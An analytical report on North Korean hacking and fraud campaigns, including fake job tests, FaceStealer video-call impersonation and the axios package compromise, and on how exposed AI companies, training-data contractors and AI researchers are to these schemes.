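On 18 September 2026, seven agencies from Japan, the United States, Germany and Australia published a joint alert about the group, which they call WaterPlum. The agencies included the FBI and Germany's foreign and domestic intelligence services. The findings came partly from private companies and partly from investigations by a special police cyber unit and local forces, according to *北朝鮮サイバー攻撃グループ「WaterPlum」* (2026), from Japan's National Police Agency.

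The agencies found that the hackers had infected at least 30,000 devices in more than 100 countries between about December 2025 and July 2026. The hackers had also taken funds or login details from over 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets and sent at least 1.7 billion yen ($10.71 million) to North Korea.

That averages about $1,530 per wallet, or roughly three days' pay for an IT worker earning $125,000 a year, though a few large wallets may account for most of the money. Starks says the whole sum came from over 7,000 wallets, but the agencies' count includes wallets from which the hackers took only login details. If they emptied a third of the wallets, the average loss per emptied wallet was about $4,600.

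The yield per device is even lower, at about $360. There were 30,000 infected devices and some 7,000 wallets, so at least three-quarters of the devices produced no wallet. A campaign like this is profitable only if each attempt costs little, which helps explain why the hackers reuse the same tests and malware.

Given these numbers, money seems to be the main motive. Spies would have little use for 30,000 devices belonging mostly to web designers and programmers, and no need to risk alerting the owners by emptying small wallets. Trend Micro also judged in 2025 that the group mainly wanted to steal cryptocurrency from software professionals.

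The hackers probably gain more than cryptocurrency. *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026) reports that they kept their access to victims' devices in the hope that a technology company would hire the victim, because they could then use the device to get into the company's systems. At least one blockchain company has confirmed that a version of this tactic led to a damaging theft.

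One such success can bring in as much money as many ordinary victims. The $740,000 that Kim Kwang Jin allegedly took from his employer in Atlanta equals the average yield of more than 480 wallets. The hackers can infect thousands of developers and wait for one to get a job with access to that much money.

The alert's total works out to about $16 million a year, less than a twentieth of the lowest recent estimate for the worker scheme, $350 million. The comparison is rough because the $16 million covers only money that investigators traced to North Korea, while the $350 million is an estimate of everything IT workers earn. The hackers may also steal more later from wallets whose login details they already have.

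In April 2026, incident responders described a campaign that used the same strains of malware against blockchain developers and stole up to $12 million. Greig calls the campaign similar to WaterPlum's. Some of the victims could be the same people, so adding this total to the alert's might count some thefts twice.

### Hackers who are also IT workers

The agencies say that some of the hackers are also North Korean IT workers who design and develop web systems for corporate clients. They found both groups using the same internet addresses to connect to laptop farms, use crowdsourcing services, and apply for jobs at a Japanese cryptocurrency exchange.

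The hackers' activity from these addresses is more revealing than the sharing itself, because a hacker who only sends out fake coding tests has no obvious reason to log in to a laptop farm or apply for a job. This makes the agencies' finding that some individuals do both kinds of work believable, though it leaves open how many do.

There is less evidence about who commands them. *Guidance Issued for North Korean Threat Actor* (gHale, 2026) reports that only two of the alert's seven signatories, Japan's National Police Agency and the FBI, assess that WaterPlum and some IT workers belong to the 313 General Bureau.

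The fake interviews can also supply identities for the worker scheme. TechSpot's *Hackers use fake coding tests to infect 30,000 devices* reports the agencies' warning that IT workers can use stolen identity documents to impersonate the victims. A developer who takes one of these tests may lose his savings and, months later, find that someone has applied for jobs in his name.

Japanese police learned more about both schemes when they dismantled a laptop farm, the first they had found in Japan. Greig reports that IT workers there had used face-swapping software in interviews, AI translation, and a program that spoke for them with Japanese pronunciation. Investigators also found evidence of transfers abroad worth several hundred million yen, or a few million dollars.

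Because of this overlap, a client's contractor who seems interested only in wages may work alongside people who write malware, or may write it himself. The agencies describe one IT worker who published a company's source code during a payment dispute, and another who defaced a company's website and took it offline after being hired to maintain it. Neither worker needed advanced hacking because both already had access.

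### Fake jobs at AI companies

According to the agencies, the hackers often pose as real AI companies and as companies that deal in cryptocurrency or digital collectibles. They have also used recruiting services.

Posing as an AI company helps fake recruiters attract applicants and avoid suspicion. Many AI companies are new, so an applicant may find one plausible without having heard of it. They pay engineers high salaries, and a small start-up might well have a bare website and a founder who does the interviews. An applicant who would be suspicious of a bank that recruited this way may see nothing odd about an AI start-up doing so.

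This does not show that the hackers have broken into the AI companies whose names they use. The immediate victims are the applicants, and a company may learn of the impersonation only when one of them complains. But many applicants for AI jobs already work in the field, so a fake vacancy at one AI company could give the hackers a way into another.

### UNK_DeadDrop: coding tests by email

In June 2026, Proofpoint described an apparently new group running a simpler version of the same trick. Naumaan and Rubio call the group UNK_DeadDrop and think it is very likely aligned with North Korea but distinct from the operations they already knew.

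The group sent more than 250 emails to developers at nearly 100 organisations in April and May. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto* reports that each email linked to a project on GitHub or GitLab that posed as a coding assignment. The instructions were to copy the project and open it in an editor such as Visual Studio Code or Cursor. Some emails advertised jobs, including one for an "agent lead" developer, and others asked for a code review.

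Most of the targets were in the United States, in fields such as technology, education and finance. The group was especially interested in cryptocurrency companies. It pretended to recruit for real companies, including Ondo Finance, according to SC Media.

Contagious Interview usually starts with a conversation on a job site or social network, and the hackers may stage an interview before the test. UNK_DeadDrop puts the test in an email and skips the interview. Fadilpašić (2026) writes in *North Korean hackers are at it again* that UNK_DeadDrop's malware is also new. Asking for a code review widens the pool of possible victims, because developers who don't want a new job may still agree to look at someone's code.

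The shorter approach saves the hackers time but gives them less opportunity to win the target's trust. It may also help them reach an employer's systems, since a developer who gets the email at work could open the project on a work computer.

Two hundred and fifty emails in six weeks is very few compared with 30,000 infected devices, but Proofpoint probably sees only part of what the group sends. It is also hard to know how separate the group is from Contagious Interview. SC Media notes similarities between the two, and the same people could be trying out new tools. The dangerous step for a developer is the same either way.

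### Video calls with a familiar face

In the largest thefts in this family of scams, North Korean hackers impersonate people the target already knows rather than offer a job. The FBI warned of this scheme, which it calls FaceStealer, on 12 November 2026. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) reports losses of more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months.

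The hackers start with someone whose computer they have already infected. They take over the victim's account on Telegram or another messaging service, lock the victim out, and read the old conversations. Then they write to the victim's contacts and suggest a call to catch up, discuss working together, or talk about an investment. With valuable contacts, they can mention details from past conversations with the victim.

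According to *The 6 stages of FaceStealer* (Matthews, 2026), the hackers sometimes arrange the meeting through a genuine scheduling service such as Calendly. Shortly before the call, the target gets a link to a lookalike of Zoom or Microsoft Teams that the hackers control.

When the target joins, they see a real recording of their friend, which the hackers secretly made with the friend's webcam while the friend was waiting for an earlier fake call to begin. The target then gets a message that the others cannot hear them, with a link to fix the sound. The fake sound problem also keeps the target from expecting the friend to answer questions, which a recording cannot do.

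The fix installs malware. While the target waits, the hackers also record the target's webcam, and they can use the video of that person's face to deceive the next target. The FBI has seized more than 900 of these recordings and computer systems the hackers used.

The FBI's account is mostly about genuine recordings of people the target knows, although the full headline of The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) refers to deepfake video calls. These recordings need no AI, and looking for the visual glitches of a deepfake will not expose them. According to the Justice Department, the hackers also use deepfakes to imitate well-known people in the cryptocurrency industry.

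FaceStealer brought in about $22 million a month, some 17 times as much as investigators traced from WaterPlum. The difference probably comes from the choice of victims. WaterPlum targets job seekers broadly, whereas FaceStealer spreads through the contacts of people who already own or manage cryptocurrency. In several cases, the hackers also waited months, sometimes more than a year, for a wallet's balance to grow before they emptied it.

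The FBI attributes FaceStealer to a group with many names, including BlueNoroff, Sapphire Sleet and UNC1069. DiMolfetta (2026), in *FBI disrupts intricate North Korean fake-call scheme*, reports that the United States also announced court orders on the same day covering $1.2 billion stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Justice Department blames that theft on a different North Korean group, TraderTraitor, so it is not part of the $400 million.

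### The axios compromise

The FBI addressed its November warning to the maintainers of open-source software as well as the cryptocurrency industry. A maintainer, often a volunteer, looks after a piece of software that anyone can use. Hackers who take over a maintainer's account can carry out a supply-chain attack, sending malware to everyone who downloads the software.

On 31 March 2026, the hackers took over a maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript package that programs use to send and receive data over the web. Both versions pulled in a second package, which installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS or Linux.

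The maintainer, Jason Saayman, later said they had tailored their approach "specifically to me" (The Hacker News, 2026). Someone contacted him posing as the founder of a well-known company, having copied the founders' likenesses and the company itself. They then invited him to a real Slack workspace, a private chat area, with the company's branding. It had channels where people appeared to be sharing the company's LinkedIn posts.

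A meeting on Microsoft Teams followed, and the hackers got malware onto his computer. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces parts of Saayman's own report for a mailing list of open-source security specialists. The preparation resembles Operation Dream Job more than a mass-produced coding test, but here the hackers wanted their victim's ability to publish software that other people would install without checking it.

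Google's threat researchers attributed the attack to UNC1069, according to The Hacker News (2026). UNC1069 is one of the FBI's names for the group behind FaceStealer, so the attack came from different hackers than those behind Contagious Interview. The method supports Google's conclusion, because the FBI says this group uses fake meetings and tries to corrupt open-source software.

Datadog Security Labs compared the methods with those of TeamPCP, a group that was another possible culprit at the time, and concluded with reasonable confidence that the two campaigns were unrelated. TeamPCP had attacked several other software packages earlier in March, including LiteLLM, which developers use to connect programs to AI models.

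The poisoned versions stayed online for about three hours. Axios is downloaded over 300 million times a week, according to Techzine, or more than 5 million times in an average three hours. Far fewer computers would have received the malware, since many projects are set to use an older version and the same project may download the package repeatedly. The attack still reached companies that had never dealt with the hackers. Datadog, a monitoring software company, found that the attack had affected several components it maintains.

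OpenAI disclosed on 10 April, in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), that one of its automated processes had also downloaded and run a poisoned version of Axios. The process helped to sign OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas web browser and the Codex coding tool.

Developers sign an app with a digital certificate, which a Mac uses to check who made it. The process that ran the malware had access to OpenAI's certificate. If the hackers had copied it, they could have made their own malware look like an OpenAI product, and people careful to install only genuine apps might have trusted it.

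OpenAI thinks the hackers probably did not get the certificate, because of when the malware ran and when the certificate became available to the process. It decided to replace the certificate anyway, and told Mac users to update their apps by 8 May. It also arranged to prevent Apple's approval of new software signed with the old certificate, so Macs would block a fake app by default.

OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm and reported no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, altered its software or compromised its intellectual property. This is the company's own account of its security failure, and it inferred from timing, without proof, that the certificate was "likely not" stolen. Still, replacing the certificate was expensive and inconvenient for users, which a company trying to play down the incident would have wanted to avoid.

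The hackers deceived one man outside OpenAI, and OpenAI's systems downloaded the malware automatically. Nobody at the company had to answer a recruiter or join a fake call, and stricter checks on its job applicants would have made no difference. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that the hackers picked OpenAI as a target.

OpenAI blamed a mistake in how it had set up the process. The process identified one component by a label that could later point to different code, instead of by an identifier fixed to one exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages, so it could install one within minutes of its release. A one-day wait would have kept out both poisoned versions of axios.

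## Have IT workers reached AI companies, directly or through contractors?

North Korean IT workers have got jobs at companies that build AI products. There is no confirmed public case at a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind). But labs pay outside firms to produce the data their models learn from, and staff at one of those firms suspected that North Koreans had worked there.

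### More interviews for AI jobs

Conant and Tilley studied 130 identities used in the worker scheme and found a marked rise since mid-2023 in job interviews at AI-focused organisations. That category includes companies that sell AI and businesses that add AI to an existing product, so an online shop building a chatbot could count alongside a company that trains its own models.

Conant and Tilley think the IT workers were probably being opportunistic, applying for AI jobs because there were more of them, without moving people away from other sectors. Interviews for AI and blockchain jobs both seemed to rise in proportion to the demand for engineers. The researchers reached a similar judgement about healthcare, where IT workers mostly sought work on mobile apps, customer service systems and electronic records. Hospitals and AI start-ups can both use people who build websites.

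Amazon, which develops its own AI models, has published figures for all its IT jobs. The company had blocked more than 1,800 North Korean attempts to get these jobs, according to *How Amazon's CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers* (Kell, 2025). Applications rose by 27 percent from one quarter to the next in 2025. If they rose at that rate every quarter, they roughly doubled between the first quarter and the last.

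Amazon has rejected more than 1,800 suspected North Korean operatives since April 2024, about 90 a month, according to ITPro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800* (2025). These can hardly be 1,800 different people, since that would be more than half the MSMT's highest estimate of North Korean IT workers worldwide. Amazon more likely counted identities or applications. It probably also rejected many other North Korean applications for ordinary reasons without learning who had sent them, because the cell that Nisos studied was sending more than 16,000 applications a month to employers of all kinds.

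Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said that North Koreans were increasingly applying for AI and machine-learning roles, attracted by the high salaries and access to valuable data. He also wrote that they typically aim to get hired, get paid and send the wages home. The figure of 1,800 covers IT jobs in general, so it does not show how many applicants wanted to work on AI.

### How to tell opportunism from targeting

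North Korean applicants could use the same résumé to apply for an AI job whether they want to earn wages or to spy. To tell which motive is more common, investigators would need to know how applicants choose jobs and what they do once hired.

If IT workers' interviews for remote AI jobs rose only as fast as the number of vacancies, opportunism would explain the rise. If interviews rose fivefold while vacancies doubled, someone was probably directing the applicants towards AI. Conant and Tilley judged the rise to be roughly proportional, but they did not compare it with a count of vacancies, so outsiders cannot check this.

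Nisos' *DPRK employment fraud operation* describes a cell that focused on earning wages. More than 70 percent of the roles it pursued were in software engineering, development or data, according to Nisos. The cell did not keep trying the same few AI labs or accept a lower salary for a job closer to the models, as a team that wanted a lab's secrets would. The report says the cell avoided cybersecurity jobs that might expose it, yet one of its operatives applied to Nisos itself, an investigations company that anyone choosing targets carefully would not have approached.

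Investigators can check which files a worker opened after being hired. A front-end developer, for example, has no good reason to search for training code. The theft of export-controlled files from an AI defence contractor in California comes closest to this pattern, but the network behind it may have got into the company by chance.

The best evidence would be written orders, such as a manager's list of labs or an offer of a bonus for obtaining certain files. GitLab reported no such orders in its account of Kil-Nam Kang's cell, though other teams may have different orders.

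On present evidence, opportunism better explains the applications, but North Korea could still use the access for other purposes afterwards. Conant and Tilley expect its espionage units to start using these jobs to steal specific data, and warn that access to AI systems could help someone manipulate a model or prepare cyberattacks. This is mostly a forecast, though they see early signs that some IT workers already misuse their access.

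### Known hires, and the silence of the labs

In The Korea Daily's *Stolen IDs and laptop farms*, an anonymous San Francisco AI start-up describes hiring an applicant who used a stolen identity. Four employees interviewed him separately and did not record the calls, so nobody noticed that different people were appearing under the same name. The day after he started work, the company received an alert that his internet address matched a laptop farm in New Mexico, and it dismissed him that day. The man in Texas whose identity he had stolen then telephoned, confused because he had received the company's welcome package.

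The start-up might have employed the man for months if somebody had not already identified the laptop farm and its facilitator.

Amazon also discovered an impostor working as a contractor. ITPro, citing Bloomberg, reports that his keystrokes took more than 110 milliseconds to register, much longer than Amazon would expect from someone working in the United States. Such a delay suggests that someone is controlling the computer from far away. The contractor worked in systems development, and nothing in ITPro's report suggests that he had access to Amazon's AI models.

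OpenAI and Anthropic have written about IT workers mostly as users of their models. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes suspicious applications for remote jobs around the world, which are not evidence that anyone applied to OpenAI.

Kell's article also lists "a fake job-application platform to get hired at major AI companies" among the notable cases of 2025. The description may be wrong, because a fake platform collects other people's applications and so would be more useful to hackers posing as recruiters than to an IT worker who wants a job.

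No hire of a North Korean IT worker at a frontier lab has been confirmed, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred. A company generally has no duty to disclose that it employed an impostor, and it has a reason to keep quiet because paying a North Korean can break sanctions law. The company also may not know, since an IT worker who does acceptable work for six months and then resigns looks like any other engineer who has left.

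Companies are slow to disclose attacks even when they are clearly victims. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI labs, said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the March 2026 attack on the LiteLLM software package. Yet at the start of April, SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) described Mercor as the first to publicly acknowledge being harmed by the attackers' campaign.

Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, told journalists in April 2025 that nearly every Fortune 500 company had unknowingly hired at least one North Korean, according to The Korea Daily. That would probably include several large technology companies that develop AI. But Carmakal presumably based this on the companies he deals with. A Fortune 500 company can also have hundreds of thousands of employees, very few of whom work on AI models.

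If the 2,800 to 6,400 full-time jobs implied by the MSMT's revenue range were all in the United States and spread evenly over the country's 6 million technology jobs, a lab with 3,000 technical staff would employ roughly one to three North Korean IT workers. The true number is probably lower, and either zero or one is quite plausible for any particular lab, because labs have demanding interviews and, as Schmidt points out, it is very hard to keep up a false identity in an office.

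### How AI training contractors get their work

Someone who fails a lab's interviews might still work on its models as an AI training contractor, a person or firm hired to write, label or grade the data that models learn from. For example, a doctor might write a difficult medical question and a guide to marking the answers. The lab can then have its model attempt the question many times and train it to give answers like those that score well.

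Mercor, founded in 2023, is one of the largest suppliers of such people and has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The payments company Stripe says that Mercor connects more than 30,000 professionals a week with AI companies and other businesses. Mercor itself had only about 200 employees in the United States in December 2025.

Mercor requires new contractors to pass a background check before they start work, according to its guide *Project onboarding*. The check usually takes five working days. Contractors also sign a contract, complete a tax form, confirm a phone number and, if the project requires it, sign an agreement on confidentiality and inventions.

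According to Mercor's *ID Verification*, the contractor must also photograph a passport, national identity card or driving licence and record a short video of their face while turning their head left and right. An outside company compares the video with the document. It rejects photographs of documents displayed on a screen and detects the contractor's country from their IP address.

Mercor contractors usually repeat this identity check each time they accept a new offer. An apparently older version of the onboarding guide says Mercor required it only once, so the company seems to have tightened its rules. Another training platform says in its *Persona identity verification FAQs* that it asks for identification only after matching someone to a project or accepting their application. On both platforms, one person could therefore pass the assessment and another could pass the identity check,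 unless someone compares the recordings.

Mercor pays contractors weekly through the payment services Stripe or Wise, and tells them to use the same legal name on the offer, the payment account and the bank account. Contractors also install an app that tracks their hours. Plaintiffs suing Mercor allege that it also monitors contractors' computers and shares the results with clients. Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*.

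These checks would stop many applicants with invented identities, because an IT worker with a digitally altered licence has no physical card to photograph. But a facilitator who lends their own identity can show a real licence, film their own face and receive the pay in their own account, then let somebody else do the work. Repeating the check at every offer makes this arrangement more expensive because the facilitator has to remain available, but it does not show who is doing the work between checks.

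In some ways this work suits an IT worker better than an ordinary job. Contractors install the time-tracking app on their own computers, so there may be no company laptop for a facilitator to receive. Mercor also accepts people from many countries, so the borrowed identity does not have to be American. But the worker would still need to appear to be in the right country, and could lose the income whenever a project ended.

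### The suspicions at Mercor

Forbes reported in April 2026 that Mercor staff suspected North Korean operatives of having worked there using stolen credentials. This is plausible, because North Korean IT workers look for well-paid remote technical work and Mercor offers a lot of it. But the suspicion is unconfirmed. An investigator would need to tie particular accounts to North Korea, for example through payments or logins.

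People other than North Korean IT workers also have reasons to work under a borrowed name. A programmer in a country where Mercor does not operate can earn money by using the account of someone elsewhere. Someone secretly doing two jobs might let a friend use their account. A Mercor employee who noticed a mismatched face or an odd login would be right to suspect fraud, but could not tell from that alone who was behind it.

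Former employees have separately described weak controls at Mercor. One said in Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor* that the company had no policies on payments or authorising expenses until about October 2025. Another said that during most of 2025 a manager often paid contractors through the payment app Venmo and recorded the money as special bonuses, because the payroll system could not make daily payments. The same person said the manager's father did most of the work on one project that required advanced computer science.

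Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that the founders had not known about the Venmo payments and that the company had expanded its teams and processes as it grew. Although none of these claims concerns North Korea, they suggest that in 2025 someone could be paid outside the normal system, where rules about matching names on bank accounts would have been little use. By late December, Mercor had more formal systems, according to one of the former employees.

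If IT workers did get in, the most likely harm was probably to the quality of the data. Labs pay for human expertise, but many IT workers rely on AI models to do their jobs. A lab may have received answers from a competitor's chatbot, or from its own, instead of an engineer's judgement.

### What a training supplier holds

Mercor's data breach in March 2026 was a separate event. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) reports that the attack on LiteLLM was linked to the hacking group TeamPCP, and that the extortion gang Lapsus$ later claimed to have Mercor's data. The attack did not require a false identity or a job at Mercor. It is relevant here because it gives an idea of what such a company stores.

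The stolen files reportedly totaled about four terabytes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. These figures come from court filings and the hackers, who had an interest in making the theft sound large. Samples that Lapsus$ published appeared to include Slack messages and records from an internal ticketing system.

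The breach may also have exposed how Mercor's clients select data and instruct the people who label it, as well as parts of their training strategy. Reports that the hackers had obtained clients' datasets were unconfirmed when Nolan wrote on 2 April. Meta paused its work with Mercor because of the possible exposure, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running.

Marking guides can be valuable to a competitor even without any of the model's code. If a lab suddenly orders thousands of problems in one branch of biology, a competitor can infer what the next model is supposed to be good at. The guides also show what the lab counts as a good answer, which the lab may have needed many experiments to work out. Several labs use the same supplier, so one theft could expose all of them.

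North Korea would need a lot of computing power to train a leading model from such material, but it could sell the material or demand money to keep it private. Lapsus$ began auctioning Mercor's data within days. The identity documents and interview videos would also help IT workers and others create false applicants, though there is no public evidence that North Koreans obtained them.

### What each kind of worker could reach

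A single AI training contractor can see far less than a thief who copies the supplier's files. Most contractors need only the instructions and tasks for their own project. But on some Mercor projects, contractors log in to clients' code repositories and to tools such as Slack, GitHub and Jira, which teams use to discuss and track their work. A contractor on one of these projects could learn a lot about a client that never interviewed them.

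The table compares this with three other ways into a lab. It describes a typical arrangement, and each lab sets its own rules.

| Worker | Who checks their identity | What they can usually see | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research employee | The lab | Unpublished methods and results, training code, sometimes model weights | Specialist interviews, and colleagues who expect detailed discussion |
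| General software engineer | The lab | Product code, internal documents and chat, sometimes customer data | Barriers between product and research systems |
| Staffing-agency placement | Mainly the agency | Whatever the client opens to them, possibly at several clients | Narrower accounts, if the client sets them up |
| AI training contractor | The training-data supplier | Instructions, tasks and marking guides; on some projects, code and chat | Usually confined to assigned projects |

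Research employees usually have the most valuable access, but research jobs are the hardest for an IT worker to get. The cell that Nisos studied received about one offer for every 2,200 applications, mostly for much more ordinary roles. A research team would expect a new colleague to have published work or former collaborators, and to explain their ideas without preparation. A skilled stand-in could pass one interview but would struggle to give such explanations every week.

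Job titles don't reliably show how much access a worker has. Conant and Tilley note that software developers often receive elevated permissions as soon as they start. An engineer who maintains a lab's training computers may have access to more than a researcher who studies one narrow problem, but a front-end developer may have no more access to the models than customers do. IT workers mostly apply for front-end and general programming jobs, so they are more likely to have this limited access.

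Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, would be the most valuable thing to steal. Anyone who copies them can run the model if they have enough computers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes. Uploading that over a home connection at 100 megabits a second would take nearly two days, and a lab that monitors large transfers would have a good chance of noticing.

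The recordings that IT workers make for their bosses could easily capture a page of training code, a marking guide or a discussion of why an experiment failed. Most IT workers who got into a lab could more realistically take this kind of material than the model weights, which, at two terabytes, are too large to capture by recording a screen.

This kind of access is probably easier to get through a staffing agency than through a job at the lab itself. The client may rely on the agency's checks, and one worker can serve several clients, as the operative in Moscow described by GitLab did. The agency may even be a front, as McKenzie alleges of MageHire. Conant and Tilley therefore advise companies to require the same identity checks and access limits for a supplier's staff as for their own employees.

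## How exposed are leading AI researchers to fake job offers?

An IT worker seeking a research job at a frontier lab has to convince several specialists that he is one of them, while a hacker posing as a recruiter only has to persuade one researcher there to open a file. There is no public case of North Korean hackers doing this to a frontier lab researcher, but they have done it to drone engineers and have fooled security researchers with offers to work together. AI researchers probably get more messages from strangers offering lucrative jobs than either group does.

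### How many people do frontier research?

About 519,000 people in the United States had jobs developing AI systems in March 2026, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. That figure includes people who adapt or deploy AI systems, so most of the 519,000 probably never work on a frontier model.

Estimates of the frontier workforce are much smaller and rougher. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that the fiercest competition was over fewer than 1,000 research scientists worldwide. In *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, Mealha (2026) thinks perhaps only a few hundred people can build frontier systems at scale, but gives no method for this estimate.

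The labs' own numbers are higher. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, indicated in a podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), that the company's core research group had about 500 people in December 2025. The whole company had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart from the news site The Information. Google's paper on its Gemini 2.5 models has 3,295 authors, as Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers* reports.

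We can't just add these figures together. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI companies, notes that many OpenAI employees work in support roles, and Google employees in similar roles may not be counted as AI staff. A paper with thousands of authors may also credit people who made small contributions.

The estimates differ mostly because they count different groups. A few hundred people may be able to lead the development of a frontier model, while several thousand help build one. Hackers would be interested in the larger group because access matters more to them than talent.

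Some researchers outside the labs may be targets too. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Some of them work at universities and small non-profits, which usually have less money for security than labs do.

AI hiring became more concentrated among the biggest recruiters. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked people in AI jobs who changed employer in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10 percent of companies that hired the most of these workers took 73 percent of them in 2022, up from 55.8 percent in 2010. But the equivalent share for other workers was about 83 percent, so AI hiring was less concentrated than other hiring. The data end in 2022 and cover all kinds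 of AI jobs, so they don't show what share of the frontier workforce is at three or four labs.

### How labs recruit

In most professions, a stranger who offers someone a fortune is probably a fraud, but some AI researchers do receive real offers of this kind. In 2025 Meta offered some of them as much as $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a list of people he wanted to hire and visited some of them at home.

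Chen says Meta tried to recruit half of his direct reports before it hired anyone from OpenAI, and that all of them declined. He has also delivered soup to people he wanted to hire from Meta.

Offers this large go only to the handful of researchers who have built the biggest models, according to Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025). But a fake recruiter doesn't need to promise $300 million. Fortune reports that many top researchers already earn high six-figure or low seven-figure salaries, so an offer of $2 million would be both tempting and believable.

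Researchers also can't dismiss a start-up just because it is obscure or has no product. Mealha notes that Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, reached a valuation of about $32 billion in 2025 without releasing a commercial product.

Job changes are common even among the most senior AI researchers. Within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for his work at Google, left for Anthropic. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) reports that some researchers expect their bargaining power to fall as AI automates more of their work. Those researchers have a good reason to answer recruiters now, while offers are still high.

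Interviews at AI labs may also become less familiar. Chen has suggested that candidates could talk to a special version of ChatGPT that would judge whether they were good enough to work at OpenAI. If labs start doing this, candidates may not be suspicious when a recruiter asks them to install an unfamiliar interview program.

### Does a small field protect its members?

Chen said of the people labs compete to hire that "everyone kind of knows who they are". A North Korean hacker could find out too. The Gemini paper lists thousands of names, and The Information's chart shows more than 30 of the most powerful people at OpenAI, with the data available as a downloadable spreadsheet.

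The field is also small enough for hackers to study everyone in it. If a hacker spent a week preparing to approach each of 1,000 researchers, a team of 20 could cover all of them in a year. Operation Dream Job probably had at least that many staff in 2020, by ClearSky's estimate, and AI should speed up the hackers' preparation.

On the other hand, researchers who know one another can check an offer. Someone who gets a message that appears to come from Anthropic probably has a friend or former colleague there who can tell them whether the recruiter is real. They can ask that person even if they may not want their own lab to know they are thinking of leaving. A multimillion-dollar offer would also normally involve meeting senior people, and a hacker can imitate Zuckerberg's writing style much more easily than he can impersonate him in person.

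But this check protects researchers only if they do it before opening any file from the recruiter. In Operation Dream Job, the attackers often put the malware in the job description, which a candidate would want to read before deciding whether to meet anyone.

Hackers can also take over the account of the friend who is supposed to confirm the offer, as they did in FaceStealer. Because people in this field know each other so well, hackers could use one stolen account to make believable introductions to dozens of researchers at several labs.

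News of an attack would spread through the same friendships among researchers. The hackers behind Contagious Interview can easily find new targets when developers become suspicious, but only a few thousand people build frontier models. A clumsy approach to one of them could put most of the others on guard.

The size of the field affects the worker scheme differently, because there are few research jobs to apply for. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI in March 2026. They also found that OpenAI's 21 openings for work on its own chips were 3 percent of its listings, which implies about 700 listings in total and roughly 50 in research. One listing can lead to several hires, but this is still a poor market for a team that relies on applying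 in bulk, like the cell Nisos studied. Interviewers may also know the people an applicant claims to have worked with.

In a small field, it is therefore harder to get a research job under a false identity but easier to find and study the people who hold those jobs. Whether those people are also easier to deceive depends on how often they check an offer before opening anything sent with it.

### Would North Korea bother?

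The best reason to think AI researchers are fairly safe from North Korean hackers is that the hackers mostly want money and have easier ways to get it. Contagious Interview and FaceStealer both steal cryptocurrency, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that UNK_DeadDrop does too. Operation Dream Job aims more at stealing secrets, but its known targets are mainly in defence and aerospace.

But AI researchers are also rich, so a thief with no interest in AI might still target them. Much of their wealth is in company shares, which a hacker can't steal by infecting a laptop, but some presumably own cryptocurrency. A hacker searching a researcher's computer for a cryptocurrency wallet could also find the password to a lab's systems.

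WaterPlum waits for a technology company to hire its victims, a tactic that suits AI research, where people change jobs often. A personal laptop infected while its owner worked at a start-up would still be infected after the owner joined a frontier lab.

A fake recruiter can also learn secrets without malware. Apple is suing OpenAI and alleges, according to Axios, that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. If Apple is right, candidates revealed secrets to a genuine employer, and a fake one could ask the same questions. Candidates expect to discuss their work in interviews, and security software cannot detect when they reveal too much on a video call.

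Making money from a lab's secrets is harder than emptying a cryptocurrency wallet, which helps explain why researchers may not be a priority. But if preparing an attack takes less work in the future, North Korean hackers could target researchers without giving up more profitable targets.

### Known attacks on AI researchers

The best-documented attack on AI specialists was a set of emails sent in May 2024 by a group that Proofpoint calls UNK_SweetSpecter. It did not involve a job offer, and the evidence points to China rather than North Korea. According to Proofpoint's *Security Brief*, the emails went to what appeared to be fewer than ten people, all seemingly with a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name.

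The hackers wrote about an AI tool from a free email account, showed an interest in reaching "technical personnel", and attached an archive called "some problems". The archive contained a shortcut that displayed a harmless document while installing SugarGh0st, a remote access trojan that can record keystrokes and steal data.

Proofpoint did not consider the malware or the method sophisticated. The hackers chose their targets very carefully, but finding them would not have been hard, since almost all of the email addresses in the group's known campaigns appeared to be public.

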